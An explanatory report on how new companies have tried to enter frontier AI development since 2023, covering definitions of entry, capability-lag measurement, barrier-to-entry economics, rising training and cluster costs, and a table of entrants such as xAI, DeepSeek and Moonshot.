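# Entry into frontier AI development since 2023 despite rising training costs

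## What counts as entering frontier AI development?

Frontier AI development means building general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. These models can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas most older AI systems did one job each. In early 2023 the incumbents, the companies already building frontier models, were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The cost of training a leading model has multiplied since then, yet new companies have kept trying to enter, including xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. How many of them succeeded depends on the definition of entry. Judging how hard it was also requires a definition of a barrier to entry, which economists have disagreed about since the 1960s.

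### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit the patterns in a body of data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. Some also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is cheap, but it requires a stronger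 model that already exists, so it cannot advance the frontier on its own.

Most of the computing happens before the final training run. Developers test ideas, generate artificial training data and discard much of the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to the final runs behind released models. A newcomer that budgets only for the final run therefore leaves out most of its computing costs.

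Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary processors would be far too slow. The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers put them together in data centres with fast networks, heavy cooling and a large power supply. A company can build or rent these data centres.

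### Three tests of entry

Almost any start-up can call itself a frontier lab. Three tests with fixed cut-offs are harder to pass by announcement:

- A company *attempted* entry if it raised or committed at least $1 billion for general AI models, or trained one with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- It *reached* the frontier if a model it released came within six months of the best on a broad capability index.
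- It *stayed* if it did so again at least a year later.

Each cut-off is a judgement call. A billion dollars is high enough to exclude most firms that only adapt other companies' models, and low enough to include a lab that has investors but no product yet. The word "committed" covers large companies that use their own profits instead of raising money. But money raised isn't necessarily spent on training, and a billion dollars covers less of a serious attempt's cost each year as training gets more expensive.

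The compute cut-off has a legal precedent in the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for capability, but few developers publish the figure. To find models above the cut-off, Epoch AI reviews releases from companies with enough hardware, then checks whether models from lesser-known labs match the benchmark scores of models known to exceed it. An efficient model can reach such scores with less compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, little more than a quarter of GPT-4's total, but it is a far better model. A lab that reaches the frontier below both cut-offs has still attempted entry, so passing the second test is enough to pass the first.

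Epoch AI's database of models classes a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute at its release. This definition suits the study of spending better than the study of entry, because a company can qualify by using a lot of compute even if the resulting model is not very capable. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took over seven times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, released the following month, but scored slightly lower.

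The third test includes a one-year period because one release can result from a single good idea or a single large purchase of chips. A year later, the frontier has moved and the company has to spend more money to keep up. The drawback is that a lab that first reached the frontier in July 2026 cannot pass the test before July 2027, however good its prospects.

### Measuring the distance to the frontier

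The second and third tests need a common scale. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, stops being a useful scale when the best models come close to full marks, which happens within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results link the two benchmarks so that all three models can be compared.

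Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to the observed scores, then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

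A single number can partly represent a model's range of skills. Epoch AI found an average correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. But a model built for a narrow specialty can score low overall and still excel at that specialty.

Points mean nothing in isolation, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and neither does a percentage of them. Months are easier to interpret. A company's capability lag is the time between any model first reaching a given score and the company's own model reaching it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 in the data that Epoch AI used that September. The first model to reach that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, on 5 March. The lag is a little over four months, so Kimi K3 passes the second test.

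Kimi K3 does not pass by a safe margin. The 90% interval around its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the other scores held fixed, the lag would be seven months at the bottom of that interval and less than three at the top. A pass or fail is only a best estimate for any company near the cut-off.

The number of index points that six months represents also changes over time. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step before answering, the top of the index has risen by about 14 points a year, so six months equals about 7 points. Among models without such reasoning, the top rose by 6 points a year, so six months equalled 3. A fixed cut-off in points would have been lenient in 2023 and harsh in 2026. A cut-off in months measures, at any date, how long an entrant's customers wait for what the leader already sells, which is closer to what matters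 for competition. A three-month cut-off would also have been defensible, but it would have excluded Kimi K3.

How the lag is measured matters nearly as much as the cut-off. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed ones on each day from January to May 2026. The average lag was four months if a statistical near-tie counted as catching up, and six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Day-by-day averages also run higher than lags measured at release, because a lab falls further behind every time a rival releases a model and it does not. The second test uses central scores and measures the lag at release, when each company is closest to the frontier. Other measures can make the gap look smaller still. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a figure from Stanford University's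 AI Index that puts the best Chinese models 2.7% behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023. Both can be true, since a small difference in scores may take months to close.

The index probably overstates how well entrants compare with the leading labs, for two reasons. Developers can tune models to public benchmarks, and open-weight models, which many entrants release, tend to do worse on private ones. The leading labs also hold back some of their strongest models, which therefore have no score. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), received funding from Google DeepMind, an incumbent's AI laboratory, though Epoch AI owns and runs the index. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation tried six models on its own office tasks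 in November 2026, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models that led the index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What a barrier is

Explaining what kept other firms out takes more than a record of which firms entered. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) contrasts the two dominant definitions of a barrier to entry. The economist Joe Bain held that barriers exist to the extent that established firms can keep prices above the lowest average cost of production in the long run without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that a new firm must bear but firms already in the industry do not.

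These definitions can disagree about whether the cost of a training run is a barrier to entry. Suppose a lab would earn $2.25 billion before training costs if it had no competitors, and two competing labs would earn $1 billion each (the proportions come from Schmalensee's model). Training costs each lab $1.1 billion. The first lab trains its model and makes a profit of $1.15 billion. A second lab would lose $100 million, so it doesn't enter, and the first keeps charging a monopoly price. Bain would call the training cost a barrier, but Stigler would not, because both labs face the same cost.

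Stigler's answer depends on whether newcomers bear costs that incumbents avoided. If incumbents gained their expertise when training runs were cheap, or used data that publishers now charge for, the extra cost to newcomers is a barrier under his definition too. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding*, defends Stigler's idea as the clearer one but admits that it doesn't fit ordinary usage. If a government sold exactly 100 licences to operate in an industry, at a market price open to all, Stigler would find no barrier, although the 101st firm could not get in. Carlton's larger complaint is that both definitions ignore time, even though profits that newcomers will compete away only in the distant future are, for practical purposes, lasting.

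Bain's definition is more useful for studying who enters, because in Schmalensee's model the number of entrants depends only on the entrant's cost of entry, not on what the incumbent once paid.

How much a large outlay deters entry also depends on whether the company could get the money back. A fixed cost does not vary with output while the firm stays in business, and a sunk cost is one the firm cannot recover if it leaves. Chips are a fixed cost but only partly a sunk one, because a lab that gives up can sell them or rent them out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes that SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. There are many other potential customers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at only 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. A lab that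 leaves cannot recover what it spent on salaries, electricity and failed experiments, and it can recover little of what it spent on its trained model, because rivals overtake the model within months.

Even a very large outlay would do little to deter entry if none of it were sunk, since a newcomer could enter, undercut the incumbents and leave with its money. Risk makes entry less attractive. Pindyck, in *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, calculates that the full sunk cost of entry can be far larger than the direct sunk cost once risk is included. A lab that fails alone can find buyers for its chips, but in a general slump every lab would be selling at once, and much of the spending on chips that had looked recoverable would turn out to be sunk.

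These distinctions matter when assessing a corrective tax on AI development, which would make developers pay for the risk or harm they impose on others. Such a tax could also shield incumbents from competition, even if every developer paid the same rate. If training in the example above costs $950 million instead of $1.1 billion, the second lab expects to clear $50 million, so it enters. A tax of $100 million on each developer would turn that gain into a loss and keep the lab out. The incumbent would pay the same $100 million, but it would earn $2.25 billion instead of the $1 billion it would have earned under competition. This result depends on the second lab being a marginal entrant, one whose expected return barely covers its costs. The same tax would not change the lab's decision if its backers expected to earn several times their money, or if it could not get chips, staff or customers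 anyway.

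## How much has the cost of reaching the frontier risen since 2023?

The cost of a frontier model can mean any of three things. The final-run cost covers the hardware time and energy used in the one training run that produced a released model. A lab's yearly research and development cost also includes experiments, abandoned models and staff. The cluster cost is the capital cost of the chips, buildings and power supply needed to train at the frontier. All three have risen at least tenfold since 2023, but comparing one type of cost with another exaggerates the increase. A large training site in 2026 costs about $38 billion, nearly a thousand times the roughly $40 million cost of GPT-4's final run, but none of the three costs has risen by anything close to that much.

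| Price | 2023 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $40 million (GPT-4) | $400 million (costliest known run) to $1.5 billion (model estimate) | 10 to 40 times |
| One lab's computing bill | $433 million (Anthropic, full year) | almost $40 billion a year (Anthropic, third-quarter rate) | about 90 times |
| Cluster | $800 million (GPT-4's hardware) | $38 billion (a typical one-gigawatt site) | nearly 50 times |

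Anthropic's computing bill includes the cost of running its models for customers, and the 2023 cluster figure leaves out the buildings.

### The final training run

Training hardware outlasts the run. A lab that buys $800 million of chips and trains for three months still has the chips, although newer ones have made them less valuable. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, therefore charge a run only for the value its hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume that this value falls at the rate at which newer chips offer more performance per dollar, so hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year. The hardware cost of a run is then approximately

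starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 including its share of the servers and networking. Ninety days of training use up about $2,400 of that, or 8%. Electricity adds a little, about 9% of the total on average. By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million to train on hardware that cost $800 million to buy.

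A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the price cloud companies charge to rent a chip. Cottier and colleagues found that this method gives figures about twice as high on average. They think it overstates what the leading labs pay, because those labs own their chips or have private contracts. A newcomer may have neither, so the higher figure may be closer to its costs. Both methods leave out data-centre buildings, training data and experiments. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* gives a figure of $12 million for the chip time behind DeepSeek's V3.2, which also leaves out experiments.

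Estimates for 2026 are further apart. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, which implies roughly $400 million. Matsuoka's *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), a scenario study from Japan's RIKEN research institute, puts a 2026 frontier run at about $1.5 billion.

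Much of this gap may come from timing. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of peak performance, that would take about 350 million H100-hours, or $700 million at $2 an hour. Halving this to approximate the cost to a company that owns its chips gives $350 million, close to Poleg's figure. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If costs grew by a factor of 3.5 over the following year, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, a $400 million run in mid-2025 would correspond to a $1.4 billion run in mid-2026. The two estimates are compatible, but only the lower one is based on a run known to have taken place.

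### Why the growth rates differ

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that the cost of a final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 3.5 times a year.

The growth in cost is roughly the growth in training compute divided by the growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has risen fivefold each year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023. Five divided by 1.49 is 3.4, close to Epoch AI's figure for cost. Cottier and colleagues assumed a similar improvement in hardware, 1.38 times a year. Costs in their sample grew 2.4 times a year, which implies that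 the compute used for those runs grew about 3.3 times a year.

So the disagreement is mostly about how fast training runs grew, and the two samples differ in what they cover. The older one goes back to 2016 and includes systems that played board games or drew pictures, while the newer one covers language models from 2020 on, when developers scaled them up fastest. Cottier and colleagues also had to estimate the cost of Google's own chips, because Google has never sold them. Excluding the models trained on those chips raises their growth rate to about three.

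If training costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027, the date Cottier and colleagues projected. At 3.5 times a year, they would reach $1 billion in the autumn of 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected this even sooner, forecasting in April 2024 that runs would cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two more years. His 2024 forecast was too high for OpenAI, at least, since Epoch AI estimates that all of the company's final runs that year cost about $500 million in total.

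Matsuoka expects a frontier run to cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030. This range assumes that training compute grows only 2.5 times a year, half the historical rate estimated by Epoch AI. The assumption is reasonable because the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing at the same rate, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. The range is wide because future memory prices are uncertain. High-speed memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its price jumped in 2026. Matsuoka expects the hardware cost of each operation to fall 25% a year if memory prices return to normal in 2028, but only 10% a year if the shortage lasts. In either case, a fixed tax per model would soon be small relative to the cost of the run.

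### A year of research and development

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on final runs. They also used figures that two smaller Chinese companies disclosed in stock-market filings. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, 23% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, 12% of it on final runs.

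To get these shares, Denain and Wu had to turn published training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The estimates use a range of 15% to 35% for pre-training utilisation (the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves) and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for chip prices, so each share of spending has a wide margin of error. Final runs make up a minority of spending across these ranges.

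Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, much less than the multiple of ten at OpenAI. They estimated that the hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost $90 million. Their estimate covers the work behind one model, whereas Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers did in a year, including work on models that were never released. A newcomer has to pay for all of that work, so the yearly figure is a better guide to the cost of entry.

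Staff pay adds to the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models. OpenAI credited 284 people on GPT-4, compared with 25 on GPT-3 less than three years earlier.

Anthropic has the longest public record of computing costs of any lab. It spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. This increase overstates the rise in research costs, because a growing share of the computing serves paying customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A newcomer without customers would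 need less computing but would have no revenue to pay for it.

### The cost of a cluster

The hardware behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million. Cottier and colleagues reached that figure by multiplying the number of chips by the price of servers, then adding 23% for the network that connects them. According to a forum analysis, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a frontier cluster in 2024 had 100,000 H100 chips and cost $5 billion to $7 billion. In 2025 it had 100,000 of Nvidia's next generation, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s, and cost $7 billion to $11 billion. Its forecast for 2026 was at least 400,000 of the newer chips on a one-gigawatt site, at $35 billion to $45 billion. A company that already had the 2025 system could extend it for $30 billion to $35 billion.

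Forum posts are weak evidence by themselves, but other sources roughly support these figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) values the hardware in xAI's Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, at $7 billion for 200,000 chips. That is $35,000 a chip, well below the $50,000 to $70,000 implied by the forum's 2024 range. Part of the difference is that the $7 billion excludes buildings. Recent construction loans imply a building cost of about $11 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, housing a 300-megawatt system would add about $3 billion and bring the total to about $51,000 a chip.

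The match is closer for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces Anthropic's recent deals, which include $34.5 billion of debt for just over a gigawatt of Google chips and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of buildings. Together, these contracts come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, the top of the forum's range.

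A newcomer faces this price only if it cannot rent. Epoch AI spreads the cost of the typical site over the working lives of its parts and gets $8.5 billion a year. That figure rises to $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. At $8.5 billion a year, using the whole site for nine weeks would cost about $1.5 billion, which is Matsuoka's figure for a frontier run. A lab that could rent a gigawatt site for nine weeks would therefore need about $1.5 billion plus the owner's margin, while a lab that had to build one would need $38 billion.

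Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site also takes about two years to build. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run will cost about twelve times as much when the site opens as when construction began. A newcomer's site planned around today's frontier would therefore be too small by the time it opened.

Outside lenders can provide most of the capital. They financed Google chips for Anthropic, relying on its promise to lease them for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last. Even so, a newcomer without a supplier's backing would probably pay considerably more for the same cluster, and it might not find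 a lender.

According to the forum analysis, only Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had access to frontier training compute, and any Chinese company had a tiny chance of securing a frontier cluster in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 nevertheless came within about four months of the frontier in July 2026. Cluster cost is a good measure of the spending needed to lead, but a company can come within six months of the leader for less.

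### What Anthropic has committed to spend

In early November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) adds that $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions or can be terminated. An amended filing of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Estimates based on the original October filing ranged from Forlini's $542 billion to $567 billion up to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), apparently because they counted different contracts.

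EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, nearly double Anthropic's current rate of computing spending. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. For comparison, Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash on hand in October.

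A newcomer doesn't need to match these sums to train a frontier model. Much of the capacity is for customers Anthropic expects to have, and Amodei says the company has to order it years before knowing how much revenue it will bring in. To limit the risk, Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the tenth percentile of its expectations. But some of the contracts require payment even if the capacity goes unused. Once the contracts are signed, those payments are sunk costs unless Anthropic can find someone to take over the capacity. A company with sunk costs has a strong reason to keep selling when a newcomer arrives and prices fall.

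### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The cost of matching any particular model falls over time, because developers find training methods that need less compute and better chips provide more computing per dollar. Later developers can save even more by downloading an open-weight model and building on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent open models may widen scientists' access to AI even as the overall cost of frontier training keeps rising.

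Training a model of a given quality has become cheaper. Kimi K2.5 outperforms GPT-4 on little more than a quarter of the training compute. At the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese labs, renting the compute for its final run would cost between $7 million and $33 million. GPT-4 cost $40 million by the owner's method, and perhaps twice that at rental prices. Models of a given quality have also become cheaper to use. Epoch AI found that the price per token, the unit of text by which companies charge, fell more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025.

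Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the best model of year 1 costs $100 million to train, and the cost of training the best model rises 3.5-fold each year. Suppose also that each year better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability, and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. The cost of matching any fixed model then falls by two-thirds each year.

| | Match the best model of year 1 | Match the best model of year 2 | Match the best model of year 3 |
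|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in year 1 | $100 million | | |
| Cost in year 2 | $33 million | $350 million | |
| Cost in year 3 | $11 million | $117 million | $1,225 million |

Between years 2 and 3, the cost of matching the year-2 model falls from $350 million to $117 million, while the cost of matching the newest model rises from $350 million to $1,225 million.

However, a company that always stays one year behind sees its costs grow 3.5-fold a year, as fast as the leader's, from $33 million in year 2 to $117 million in year 3. It pays about a tenth of what the leader pays in the same year. By the same arithmetic, a company six months behind, the most that the test for reaching the frontier allows, pays about three-tenths. Faster progress in training methods would lower these fractions, but the follower's costs would still grow as fast as the leader's.

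The example covers only final runs. A follower might save more on research, because it can see which ideas worked and skip the experiments that failed. If so, final runs should take a larger share of its research computing. MiniMax's 23% fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude models on a large scale. But Z.ai's 12% is close to OpenAI's 10%, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

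Matsuoka expects followers' costs to fall outright. He projects that labs will match the previous frontier by taking a free open-weight model and adding capability through distillation and further training. This would cost tens of millions of dollars in 2026, about a fortieth of a frontier run, and approach $5 million by 2030, when a frontier run would cost several thousand times as much. Free models can catch up quickly. On tests of hacking skill, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model of October 2026 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. But the $5 million excludes what the open model's developer spent on it. If developers stopped releasing such models, followers would have to pay for pre-training themselves, and their costs would again rise with the frontier's.

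## Who has entered since 2023, and who has left?

At least eleven companies have tried to enter frontier AI development since January 2023, and three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, reached the frontier. None has clearly stayed there. DeepSeek has fallen back, Moonshot reached it too recently to judge, and the evidence on xAI is inconclusive. Another three newcomers have each raised over a billion dollars for research aimed at something other than a general model.

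In the table, an asterisk marks a company founded before 2023 whose first frontier attempt came later. A dagger marks one with a research aim other than general models. Each funding total is dated, and later rounds may have added to it. A dash means there is no figure or score to compare.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Main source of computing | Model used for the lag | Lag at release | Attempted / reached / stayed |
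|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | over $40 billion, including debt (January 2026) | its own clusters | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1 month or less | yes / yes / unsettled |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | parent hedge fund's money at first | its own clusters | R1 (January 2025) | 4 months | yes / yes / no |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | over $5.5 billion (May to July 2026 alone) | rented | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 2 months | yes / yes / too early |
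| Mistral | April 2023 | about $3 billion (September 2025) | rented, with its own sites under construction | Medium 3 (May 2025) | 8 months | yes / no / no |
| Zhipu (Z.ai)* | 2019 | about $1.7 billion (January 2026) | rented | GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | 8 months | yes / no / no |
| MiniMax* | 2021 | about $2 billion (January 2026) | rented | – | – | yes / not shown / – |
| StepFun | April 2023 | about $1 billion (January 2026) | rented | – | – | probably / not shown / – |
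| Inflection* | 2022 | $1.5 billion (June 2023) | rented | Inflection-2.5 (March 2024) | about 12 months | yes / no / left |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $3 billion (April 2025) | rented from Google | – | – | yes / not shown / – |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | about $2.1 billion (October 2025) | rented | – | – | yes / not shown / – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | $2 billion (July 2025) | rented | – | – | yes / not shown / – |
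| AMI Labs† | late 2025 | $1.03 billion (March 2026) | – | – | – | money only |
| Ineffable Intelligence† | late 2025 | $1.1 billion (April 2026) | – | – | – | money only |
| Discovery Loop† | August 2026 | $1.2 billion (December 2026) | – | – | – | money only |

### How the counts come out

Most of the companies count as attempts because of the money they raised. StepFun is a borderline case, and without it the count would be ten. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence had no revenue in February 2026 and calls it a pure research bet. It still counts as an attempt because a superintelligence would be about as general as a system can get.

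The three companies marked with a dagger are harder to classify. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, works on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which wants AI to learn from its own trial and error instead of from human text. Discovery Loop has 43 people. Its four founders came from Google, and its investors include Google's parent, Alphabet. In *Our Seed Round*, its chief executive, Dean (2026), describes the aim as AI for important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. An AI that can do all of that might well have to be a general model, in which case Discovery Loop would be a twelfth attempt at one.

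xAI came closer than any other entrant. By Epoch AI's scores, Grok 4 reached 147.4 in July 2025, a fraction above OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April. Only o3-pro, released a month before Grok 4, could have got there first. Grok 3 had probably passed the six-month test already, in February 2025. To have stayed, xAI needs a qualifying model released since February 2026, the month in which SpaceX bought the company at a valuation of $250 billion. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, thinks the frontier is now largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That's a commentator's opinion and not a measurement, so it doesn't settle the matter.

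DeepSeek has a clearer record. R1 was about four months behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025. V3.2, released that December, was seven and a half months behind o3 by Epoch AI's scores. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used its own benchmarks, and the US government treats Chinese AI as a rival, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. A later DeepSeek model could still close the gap.

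Moonshot, by contrast, has been catching up with the frontier. Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind in November 2025, K2.6 was five months behind in April 2026, and K3 was a little over four months behind that July. K2.6 was the first of these to pass the test for entry comfortably, so Moonshot can't pass the test for staying until spring 2027.

Mistral and Zhipu both missed by about two months on the scores used here, though Zhipu may have come closer since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Zhipu's newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can both do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. But they think nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. If they are right, DeepSeek reached the frontier on benchmarks well before any entrant competed for the leaders' customers.

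The table leaves out large companies that pay for models from their other profits, because few of them publish what they spend. Two of them would pass the test for reaching the frontier. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8, a little over three months after o3 passed that level. That lag counts from o3's release in April 2025. Epoch AI also lists a publication date of December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, and counting from then would put Alibaba seven months behind, too late to pass. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December 2026 with a lag of 175 days, about a week inside the cut-off. Adding both companies would bring the number that reached the frontier to five.

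### How far behind the best entrants are now

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro currently provides the best available figure for how far entrants, Chinese developers and open-weight models are behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that it was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Both figures are based on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on which Kimi scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

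Raschka compared only open-weight models with the closed frontier. A closed model from xAI or Alibaba could be nearer to the frontier, so 93 days is an upper limit on how far the best entrant and the best Chinese model lag behind it.

The best entrant's lag behind the frontier has shrunk a great deal since 2023, though not steadily. In Inflection's own tests in March 2024, its newest model still scored slightly below GPT-4, which was then a year old. The lag was about four months for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and a month at most for xAI's Grok 4 that July. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind at release, a longer lag than the record xAI had set sixteen months earlier.

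Chinese models have trailed the frontier by between four and 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's comparison. In July 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged that Kimi K3 had cut the gap, previously six to nine months, to perhaps three to five. Raschka's latest figure is at the low end of that range.

Open-weight models show no such trend after 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, compared with 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. Edwards and Emberson (2026) noted in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026 was slightly longer than the three months in its October 2025 study. The best open models do now come from different developers, since Meta, which had that early success, is an incumbent rather than a newcomer.

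These lags depend on the index used. Kimi K3 was over four months behind on Epoch AI's index but only 95 days behind on the one Raschka used, even though Raschka dated K3 from the release of its weights, eleven days later. The lags also depend on the skill tested. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks chosen by Moonshot, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

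K3 looked weakest at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the strongest models did about 20 times. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* names GLM-5.3 as the best open model for this work. Even here the gap has narrowed. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put it at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and at four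 to seven months more recently.

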